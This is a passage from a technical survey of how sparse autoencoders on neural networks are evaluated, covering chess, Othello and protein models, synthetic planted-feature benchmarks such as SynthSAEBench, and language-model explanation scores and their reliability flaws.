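| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
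| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Coverage was only about 0.5, even though the labels were perfect and the probes could recover nearly everything. So if an SAE on faces has no single latent for glasses, that does not by itself justify suspecting the labels or the face network. The much higher reconstruction scores also support testing groups of latents.

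Labels can be exact and still not match the concepts a model represents. The interpretable latents in these models usually tracked "my knight" and "my opponent's knight", relative to the player whose turn it was, rather than "white knight" and "black knight". A latent that tracked "my knight" perfectly would therefore get a mediocre score against colour labels if all positions were included. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only positions in which White was about to move.

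They also chose the labels themselves. For chess they added some strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, but a network could rely on patterns that chess players have no name for. Othello remains a popular test case. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses an Othello model to study how to detect rule violations.

### Proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from words. Biologists have spent decades recording what parts of proteins do, and those records can serve as labels. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on each of the six layers of a small model, ESM-2-8M, expanding 320 neurons to roughly 10,000 latents. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

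Many of these concepts cover long stretches of a protein, which makes ordinary recall misleading. One latent fired on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside these domains, but its recall was 0.011, so its F1 would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere in it, which raised recall to 1. They still calculated precision per amino acid, so a latent that fires everywhere gains little from the change. A high score shows that a latent recognises a domain, but not that it marks where the domain begins and ends.

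By this measure, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, on both the data used to select them and held-out data. Together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons in a layer met the same threshold, covering 15 concepts. The raw counts exaggerate the SAE's advantage because it has about 32 times as many units. About 25% of latents matched a concept, compared with about 14% of neurons. The rise from 15 to 143 concepts is better evidence that the SAE helped, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to find a match.

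An SAE trained on the same network with shuffled weights matched none of the Swiss-Prot concepts, so the matches found with the original weights are unlikely to have arisen by chance. But hundreds of the shuffled network's SAE latents matched individual types of amino acid. A network can pass on a property that is plainly visible in its input without having learned anything, and glasses in a photograph may be such a property.

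Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, used a single vector for each whole protein, which is closer to a face template. Many of their latents were closely associated with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, and, in every SAE they trained, were more interpretable than neurons. The ontology is a hierarchy in which specific terms imply general ones, as sunglasses imply eyewear, so it would be a good place to test for absorption.

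Missing labels are a bigger problem for proteins than for board games. Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than 20% of the latents that Simon and Zou studied. When a latent fires on an unlabelled site, it may be wrong, or the site may have a property that biologists haven't recorded yet. Simon and Zou sensibly use such cases to suggest missing annotations, but each correct suggestion also means that the latent's original score was too low.

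*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used annotations during training to guide latents towards biological concepts. This may well produce more useful latents, but a match with those same annotations would be weaker evidence that SAEs learn such concepts without that guidance.

### How the other domains differ from faces

| | Faces | Names in sentences | Board games | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
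| Completeness of labels | 40 attributes in CelebA | The main variables of one task | Every square, some strategy | Many known functions, large gaps |
| Exactness | From measured angles to opinions | Exact | Exact | Curated, but some are missing |
| Does the network need the variable? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, to predict legal moves | Often unclear |
| Editing one variable | Possible, with side effects | Easy | Hard to isolate | Easy to make, hard to predict |
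| Likeness to large language models | Low | High, but a small model and a narrow task | Similar design, tiny subject | Similar design, different data |

The most important difference is whether the network needs the variable. A chess model can't reliably predict legal moves without tracking where the pieces are. A face-recognition network can ignore glasses and may work better if it does. It might still encode them faintly enough that a probe can detect them but an SAE gains little by giving them a latent. Poor results on faces could therefore understate how well SAEs capture variables that a network relies on, while results on board games could overstate how well they capture other variables.

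Editing is easiest with names, because replacing Mary with Mike changes one variable and leaves a normal sentence. In chess, the labels are exact but hard to change separately. The network's input is the list of moves, so putting a knight on a different square requires finding a different legal game, and it changes the labels of both the old square and the new one. In Othello, a single move can flip several discs and so change several labels at once.

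Biologists can replace one amino acid exactly, but they usually have to measure its effect on the protein. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matched latents to annotations such as "ATP binding site" and counted the positions at which a mutation reduced the matched latent's activation. The more positions were affected, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory tests. Face research has no comparable check, because nobody can independently measure how removing someone's glasses should change a face template.

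### Does a result on faces carry over to language models?

There is a reasonable argument that an SAE design's results on text should carry over to photographs. An SAE trains on vectors, with the same objective whether they come from photographs or text. Its success depends on how many features there are, how often they occur together, how strong they are and how much their directions overlap. If two networks are alike in these respects, the same SAE design should succeed or fail on both.

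Networks often differ in these respects. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls Othello a decent simple substitute for language, but reports that many more latents were active at once than in language models. In the later layers of its Othello model, the number of active latents came close to 128, the size of the activation vector. An SAE that works well when so many latents are active may not work well on text, or on faces with few attributes present.

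The best evidence for transfer concerns the classic ReLU design. It did worse than gated and TopK SAEs at editing names. In chess and Othello, it had lower coverage than SAEs trained with p-annealing, which gradually changes the penalty from the sum of the activations to something closer to a count of the nonzero ones. On Gemma-2-2B, every other design in SAEBench beat it on absorption, causal editing and two further tests of whether concepts are separate. P-annealing and gated SAEs nearly tied in the board games and were roughly even on Gemma, where p-annealing did better on absorption and gated SAEs did better at preserving the model's predictions.

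The test most similar to coverage, predicting a concept from a single latent, is an exception. Large ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents scored best on it on Gemma. But Karvonen and colleagues found that this test barely separated the designs, and Chanin found in an audit that it was noisy, so the exception may not mean much.

Advice on dictionary size transfers less well. In the board games, 8,192 latents scored better than 4,096. On Gemma, increasing the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse for most designs, and results for bird attributes were also mixed. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the board-game study compared only two sizes and scores could still decline at larger ones. But the best size in one domain could easily be a bad choice in another.

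The ranking of SAEs can change even between language models. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight SAEBench measures on Gemma-2-2B. One of these tests how well removing gender latents corrects a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but partly learned to recognise gender. On the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage on this test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents such concepts too weakly for the test to work. If so, researchers should first use a probe to check that the network represents a concept well enough to compare SAEs on it.

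The closest comparison between images and text comes from the four designs that Klotz and colleagues tested, which SAEBench also includes. Matryoshka SAEs separated concepts best on Gemma, but they responded more weakly overall to edited everyday scenes than the other designs did. In both studies, their performance held up best as dictionaries grew. The ranking might have changed because the two studies used different measures, rather than because of the move to images.

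A single latent may not generalise even within its own domain. The developers of Evo 2, a language model for DNA, reported a latent for prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this latent on other annotated genomes. It tracked prophages closely in some and fired almost at random in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations.

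Failures under favourable conditions probably transfer to language models better than rankings do. If SAEs don't give each chess square its own latent, even though the labels are exact and the network needs the information, there is little reason to expect one latent per concept in a large language model. A failure on faces is weaker evidence, because the network may barely use the attribute. Success on faces wouldn't show that SAEs will succeed on a language model, which has to represent far more than a face network does.

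No published study appears to have ranked the same SAE designs with the same measure on both faces and a language model. Such a study should include more than a handful of designs, because two unrelated rankings of four designs would match exactly one time in 24, compared with one in 5,040 for the seven designs in SAEBench. It should also train each design several times, because differences between random seeds could otherwise be mistaken for differences between domains.

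## Synthetic data with planted features

In chess and Othello, the labels are exact, but nobody knows which directions the network uses to represent the pieces. Researchers can check when a latent fires but not whether its direction is correct. With synthetic data they can check both, because they construct the activations themselves instead of taking them from a network.

To create the data, one draws $m$ random directions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ of length 1 in $n$ dimensions. For each sample, one switches a few of them on, gives each a strength and adds them up:

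$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,c_i\,f_i.$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $c_i$ is its strength. Researchers train an SAE on many such vectors without giving it the directions. A planted feature counts as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction is above a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

### Three directions in a plane

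Suppose we plant glasses, beard and hat in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(0,1),\qquad f_2=\big(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},-\tfrac12\big),\qquad f_3=\big(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},-\tfrac12\big).$$

Suppose also that an SAE has learned all three directions perfectly. Its encoder projects each vector onto the three directions and sets negative results to zero.

| Planted strengths (glasses, beard, hat) | Resulting vector | Latent activations |
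|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0, 0 | (0, 0.70) | 0.7, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0 | (0.43, 0.45) | 0.45, 0.15, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.17, 0.30) | 0.3, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, the SAE recovers it exactly. With two, it detects both but underestimates them. With three, it misses the beard and the hat. The last row is an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

A better encoder couldn't fully solve the problem, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector as those in the last row. You can't tell from the vector alone that the hat was on. A cosine test would still give this dictionary a perfect score, while an F1 test would count the missing beard and hat as errors.

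### When recovery is guaranteed

Cui and colleagues prove that a simple SAE recovers both the directions and the activations of features when the features are so rare that two are hardly ever active together and no two directions have a positive inner product. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as features, this solution is the only optimal one.

In $n$ dimensions, at most $2n$ directions can satisfy the theorem's condition on directions, so a face template of 512 numbers could have at most 1,024 features. Random directions don't satisfy the condition, since about half of all pairs have a positive inner product. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the experiments below.

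In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a particular training method recovers every planted feature if the data are sparse sums of features with nonnegative strengths and meet some further conditions. The method adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often it fires, instead of penalising activations. The proof allows for more features than dimensions, but it doesn't cover SAEs trained in the usual ways.

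*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that such theorems depend on assumptions about the data. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an SAE still returns a reconstruction when those assumptions fail. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a theorem applies.

A theorem about the best possible dictionary may also not apply to the one that training finds. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most versions of the data, some features could be on only if a "parent" feature was also on, as sunglasses require eyewear. For a single such pair, the best dictionary in theory has one direction for the parent and one for the two features combined.

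Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs and found neither full recovery nor this kind of merging. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but only 215 of 51,200 possible matches reached a cosine of 0.95. The median best cosine ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, compared with about 0.34 for 256 random directions. Doubling the training time for one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common procedure, also failed to recover all 256 features, although a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to do so.

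However, these SAEs were not very sparse. On average, 75 to 123 latents were active per sample, counting even tiny activations, though each sample had only four to eight active features. An SAE with more active latents than dimensions can reconstruct almost any input. The experiment therefore gives good reason for caution about ReLU SAEs with penalties in the tested range, but it is weaker evidence about designs that directly limit the number of active latents.

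### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues tested four such designs. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.8.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also found almost none. Yet all three explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which might look like a reasonable reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because its strict limit on active features in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

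They then made the feature frequencies uneven, as they probably are in real networks. The most common features were on in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Those percentages give a rare feature as much weight as a common one. If TopK's 43% were exactly the most common features, they would account for about 99% of all the times any feature was on. The 7 to 9% would likewise account for 50 to 59%. On faces, an SAE with similar results might capture smiles and glasses but miss bindis. That would be a modest loss for reconstructing templates but a serious one for finding rare attributes.

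Cross-talk between features is also high in this test. It is nearly half as large as the signal, compared with about a quarter in the earlier example of 32 active features in 512 dimensions. Even if an encoder had all 3,200 directions right, if it measured each with a single projection, dozens of inactive features would look as strong as an active one on a typical sample. Nelson and colleagues likewise note that a simple encoder can struggle to find the right activations even when the dictionary is known.

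TopK's 99.9% refers only to directions, so its latents may still have fired on many wrong samples. If so, an F1 test, the only kind available for faces, would have given the same SAE a much worse score.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success an artifact of the simple setup, because on language-model activations it barely beat their half-frozen controls. But they measured this with tests they consider too weak to show whether an SAE has found real features, so the comparison doesn't show whether TopK's advantage carries over to real networks.

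### SynthSAEBench

Real features are rarely independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore planted 16,384 features with more realistic relations between them, in 768 dimensions:

- Two thirds of the features form 128 family trees. A feature can be on only if its parent is, and features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal.
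- Some features tend to be on together for other reasons.
- The target frequencies range from 40% of samples down to 0.05%, and an average of 34 features are on at once.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe this is always true of SAEs trained on large language models.

They score directions and activations separately. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features, using each at most once, and averages the cosine similarity over the pairs:

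$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}}|\cos(d_j,f_i)|,$$

where $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. F1 compares when each latent fires with when its best-matching feature is on, averaged over latents. This differs from the matching score for birds or faces, which averages over attributes and so penalises an SAE for every attribute it misses. In SynthSAEBench, an SAE with 4,096 latents can't give three quarters of the features a latent of their own, but it could still have a perfect F1.

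No SAE scored close to perfect. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with an F1 of up to about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974, so a linear probe could recover most of what the SAEs missed. SAEs with more active latents detected more of the true cases but had more false positives.

Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. They pick one latent at a time, subtracting its contribution from the vector before picking the latent that best fits the remainder. This should help with cross-talk, since each choice takes the earlier ones into account.

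To find out what went wrong, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. Fewer dimensions make the planted directions overlap more. Other SAEs reconstructed the data less well, as expected, but matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed it better while their MCC and F1 fell. They were apparently using accidental overlaps to fit the vectors with combinations of latents largely unrelated to the planted features. On real activations, where the true features are unknown, only the improved reconstruction would have been measurable.

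Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over to language models because their benchmark reproduces several known patterns. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on both their benchmark and SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. This is encouraging, but reproducing known patterns is weaker evidence than predicting something new.

The results also depend on how the SAEs are trained. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last. They measured the average cosine between planted features and their closest matches:

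| SAE type | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK in their main comparison, so its lead doesn't contradict their results, but Matryoshka's last place does. One possible reason for the difference is that they used an extra loss term to reduce the number of Matryoshka latents that never fire. The higher scores with 100 active latents are less impressive than they look, because only about a third as many features are on. An SAE can have good directions at that setting and still produce many false positives.

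### Testing the tests

Planted features can also show whether the usual SAE tests give higher scores to SAEs that match the true features better. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity. He added deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, built from the first 4,096 planted directions and their exact activations. He then recreated three of SAEBench's tests with planted features and checked whether SAEs with better MCC or F1 also scored better on those tests.

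- Sparse probing predicts whether a feature is on from a few latents. Some tasks combined two or three features with "and" or "or", since a human concept may cover several features, as glasses cover sunglasses and clear lenses.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned two features at once, and measures how well switching off some latents removes the unwanted one. The test with professions and gender described earlier is of this kind.
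- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks that related classifiers are less affected.

The table shows each test's rank correlation with the true quality of the SAEs. A good test should have a clearly positive correlation with at least one of the two scores.

| Test | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
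| Sparse probing, 4 latents | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Only sparse probing passed. It also correctly gave better SAEs little or no credit for predicting features they had no room to learn. Its main weakness is that it stops distinguishing between good SAEs too early. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

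Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 latents, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin recommends abandoning both this test and targeted probe perturbation. His results also cast doubt on the earlier finding that Matryoshka SAEs removed gender better on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M, since the test may be at fault.

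Synthetic data with planted features cannot be used to check the explanation score, which requires real text to describe, or the causal-editing test with Paris and Japan, which requires a real language model to edit.

Sparse probing is the closest of these tests to matching latents with face labels, so its success is encouraging for that approach. However, a probe can use a different threshold for each latent, whereas the basic matching score counts any activation above zero as firing. One could also check the edit score and matching pursuit over groups of latents on the same planted data. The edits would be exact, because one can add or remove $c_i f_i$ without changing anything else.

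### Known objects in real networks

A test can use known features but let a network learn how to represent them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a tiny network that compresses 32 input features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten, much as a face network may drop lighting. A TopK SAE with 128 latents, about four of them active at a time, recovered all 22 in each of three training runs. SAEs with the usual penalty on total activation recovered 77% at the same sparsity.

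Both designs did worse with more active latents. With about 15 active, the SAE with the penalty recovered only 15% of the features. This was barely better than chance, since 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match about 11% of the features at the study's threshold of 0.90.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, went a step closer to real data. They made collages of four objects, such as different kinds of gem, and ran them through image networks including DINOv2. There were twelve datasets, each with 2,000 collages made from a set of 9 to 20 objects. The SAE had one latent per object. For object $j$, the score was the best accuracy that any latent and threshold could achieve:

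$$\text{Accuracy}_j=\max_{i,\,\lambda}\;P\big(\mathbf 1\{z_i>\lambda\}=y_j\big),$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the object is in the collage. TopK SAEs averaged 0.81 to 0.83 across four networks. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced, reached 0.95 to 0.96.

The TopK scores are worse than they sound. Each collage contains only four objects, so a latent that never fires is right 56% of the time when there are nine possible objects and 80% of the time when there are 20. Such a latent would have an F1 score of zero.

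In an archetypal SAE, every direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors or of cluster centres computed from them. This probably suits collages well, because if the objects are combined at random, averaging all the collages with a ruby nearly cancels out the other gems, leaving the ruby and a background that all collages share. On faces, averages would mix correlated attributes, as they did for glasses and wrinkles in the earlier example. Collages are also an easy case because 20 or fewer objects fit into hundreds of dimensions without sharing them.

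Fel and colleagues also compared dictionaries with directions that a network is known to use. An image classifier's last layer has one weight vector for each class, such as "rabbit", and they measured how closely the best-matching latent matched its direction. For one network, ConvNeXt, the average score was about 0.17 for TopK SAEs of every size and up to 0.56 for a relaxed version of the archetypal SAE.

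A low score here isn't necessarily a failure, because the direction that best separates rabbits from other animals may differ from the direction in which rabbits move the activations. Face-recognition networks trained to classify people have similar weight vectors, but each vector represents an individual, so they don't provide reference directions for glasses or age.

### What faces add

| | Planted features | Collages | Faces |
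|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the activations | A formula | A real image network | A real face network |
| List of features | Complete | All objects, but not textures or positions | Partial |
| Quality of labels | Exact | Exact | From measured angles to opinions |
| True directions | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Changing one feature | Exact | Easy, by swapping an object | Possible, with side effects |
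| Features that occur together | The experimenter decides | The experimenter decides | The photographs decide |

With planted features, an unmatched latent must be a mistake, a mixture or a duplicate. If a planted feature has no matching latent, the reason can't be that the network discarded the attribute.

But the synthetic data are built to fit the hypothesis that SAEs depend on, since every planted feature is a straight direction and every vector is a sparse sum of these directions. Head angle might form a curve in face templates, and a benchmark with only straight directions can't test how an SAE would handle that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this limitation, and add that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate.

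They therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, arguing that an SAE design that fails when the hypothesis is true by construction is very unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways. For example, the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions might be more crowded than the features in a face template, so an SAE could fail on the synthetic data and still work on faces.

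Face labels could make planted data more realistic. One could use the 40 labels of each CelebA photograph as the values of $b_i$, assign each label a random direction in 512 dimensions and add unlabelled features as background. Beards and glasses would then occur together as often as they do in CelebA. Suppose an SAE trained on this data recovered the glasses direction, but an SAE trained on the real templates had no glasses latent. The missing latent would probably not be due to the rarity of glasses or their correlation with other labelled attributes. It would be more likely that the face network represents glasses weakly, or in a form other than a single direction.

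## Scoring latents by language-model explanations

Unlike face labels and planted features, scoring by explanation does not require anyone to list the properties in advance. One language model describes what activates a latent, a second uses the description to predict when the latent will activate, and the accuracy of those predictions is the autointerpretation score. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), most evaluations of SAE interpretability use this method.

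### Describing a latent and testing the description

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, print the instructions they gave to the explainer and judge models. For one latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it and marked the words on which it fired. These included "round" in a description of a bowl and "circular" in one of lunar craters. The explainer had to summarise the marked words in 30 words or fewer, and wrote that the latent fires on words for round or circular shapes. The judge then read this description and 15 new, unmarked passages, and listed those where it predicted the latent would fire. One new passage mentioned the "eleventh round" of a racing series, so the judge had to decide whether the latent tracks the shape or just the word.

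There are three common versions of the test, which differ in what the judge predicts:

- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this in 2023 to explain single neurons.
- In detection, the judge predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage.
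- In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token and works well only with a fairly capable model. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues therefore added detection and fuzzing, which need only a yes-or-no answer from the model.

### A detection score by hand

SAEBench uses detection. Karvonen and colleagues test each latent on 14 passages: the two that activate it most, two more drawn with a probability proportional to their activation, and ten random ones. The score is the judge's accuracy. For the latent for round shapes, the result might look like this:

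| Passages | Latent fires on | Judge expects it on | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 strongest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 weighted by activation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 random | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Total: 14 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The score is 12/14, or 0.86. A judge that always answered "none" would get 10/14, or 0.71, so 0.86 is only halfway between that baseline and a perfect score. F1 shows the difference more clearly, since it is 0.75 for the answers in the table and zero for always answering "none".

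The lowest meaningful score depends on the mix of passages. Gerasimov and colleagues say they follow SAEBench's defaults, but they list two top passages, ten weighted by activation and only two random ones. With that mix, a judge that always answered "all" would score 0.86, which would be a respectable score under SAEBench's defaults.

A test needs some passages that activate the latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. A random sample would probably contain neither, so a judge could get a perfect score, whatever the description, by predicting that the latent never fires.

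Detection also ignores how strongly a latent fires. Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three passages with low, medium and high activation and ask it to rank them. They tested this on 80 synthetic latents, each with a correct description and one that swapped medium and high. Ranking favoured the correct description for all 80 latents, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. The test gave ranking an advantage, because both descriptions predicted firing on the same inputs. Still, ranking would suit a face latent whose activation varies with head angle.

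### Agreement with people

Jin and colleagues asked three annotators to do both models' tasks for 30 latents. The annotators' predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini, the judge, 97.3% of the time. The resulting scores agreed less well, with correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three annotators.

Both findings can be true because most passages are easy to judge; a passage about Facebook, for example, clearly has nothing to do with round shapes. Each annotator disagreed with the model on only about 12 of 450 passages, but a few hard passages can separate a good score from a mediocre one. The correlations are therefore the better guide to whether the model can rank latents as people would.

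Another way to validate the method is to give the judge the wrong description. Chen (2026) did this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* for 49 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. The predictions of Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when the descriptions were right and 0.01 when they were shuffled between latents. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.02. The descriptions therefore help the judges predict activations, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

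A latent that is easy to describe isn't necessarily useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the explanation scores of 90 SAEs with how well their latents steered a language model's output. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation disappeared when they used only the latents that changed the model's predictions most.

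### Counting marks instead of reading

A judge can also score well without a description if the test reveals the answers. Chen found this flaw in fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their descriptions and scores. Each test has passages that activate the latent and others that don't. In the activating passages, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In the others, it marks random tokens, but bases their number on a count of all active tokens in the activating passages, including weak ones. As a result, the non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones had 1.9.

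Chen's rule counts the marks in a passage and ignores the words. The answer is "no" if the count equals the number of marks the software gives to non-activating passages, and "yes" otherwise. In one test, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so the rule got all 25 passages right. Over 1,001 tests of 500 latents, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of passage, was 0.969. The language models given the descriptions reached 0.838.

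The rule had some advantage because Chen supplied it with how many marks the non-activating passages had. A version that inferred this from the marks scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of latents from Gemma-2-2B, its lead was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

The language models don't seem to have relied on the flaw. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, while that of Llama-3.1-70B changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that any published ranking of dictionaries was wrong. But a score of 0.84 on these tests is, by itself, weak evidence that a description is good, because a rule that ignores the description can score higher. SAEBench's detection test doesn't have this particular problem because its passages have no marks.

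Simulation can reward something other than finding the right words. Its tests usually mix passages that strongly activate a latent with random ones, so a judge gets some credit just for telling the two kinds apart. Chen separates this credit from the rest:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $r$ is the usual score, $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between passage averages. $B$ and $\hat B$ are the shares of the variation in true and predicted activations that lie between passages. On 400 of the neurons OpenAI released, a predictor that knew only each passage's average activation would score 0.288, while GPT-4 with the descriptions scored 0.160. Reporting $r_{\text{within}}$ separately would show whether a description identifies the right words or only the right passages.

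### How much the settings matter

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a latent's score changes when only the test changes. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

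where the first variance is between latents and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. It is near 1 if the latents keep their scores and near 0 if the scores are mostly noise. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B, a larger language model:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
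| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely changed when only the wording changed, but a different draw of passages changed the ranking of the latents almost completely. On either score, the top ten latents from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

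These settings also mattered more than the design of the SAE. For simulation on Pythia, which passages were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the design for less than 7%. The three designs might be about equally interpretable, so this doesn't prove that the test misses real differences between them. Some sensitivity to the text is also legitimate, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also low between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is less convincing.

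Average scores over many latents vary much less than scores for single latents. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A researcher might therefore use the averages to compare whole face dictionaries, but one test would be weak evidence that a particular latent represents glasses.

### High scores from random networks

Heap and colleagues found a different problem. SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers score about as well as those trained on real ones. The paper's original title described this as SAEs interpreting random transformers, but the title of the 2026 conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, attributes the result to the metrics.

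The result makes sense if a latent can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network has learned. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so an SAE could have a latent for the word "round", and a judge would easily predict when it fires.

Later work supports this reading. Korznikov and colleagues found that half-frozen dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Latents from a GPT-2 with random weights also scored highly, but they did not recur between SAE training runs. Checking whether latents recur may therefore catch some cases that explanation scores miss.

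Labels can separate trained and random networks more clearly if they describe something a network has to compute. In the chess experiments, for example, SAEs could reconstruct the board from the trained network but not from one with random weights. Labels for things plainly visible in the input, such as glasses, may not help.

### Finding the odd one out

A low explanation score can mean that the latent is incoherent or that the explainer described it badly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) rule out the second possibility by not using a description. They show a person or a language model five passages, four that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and ask which is the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

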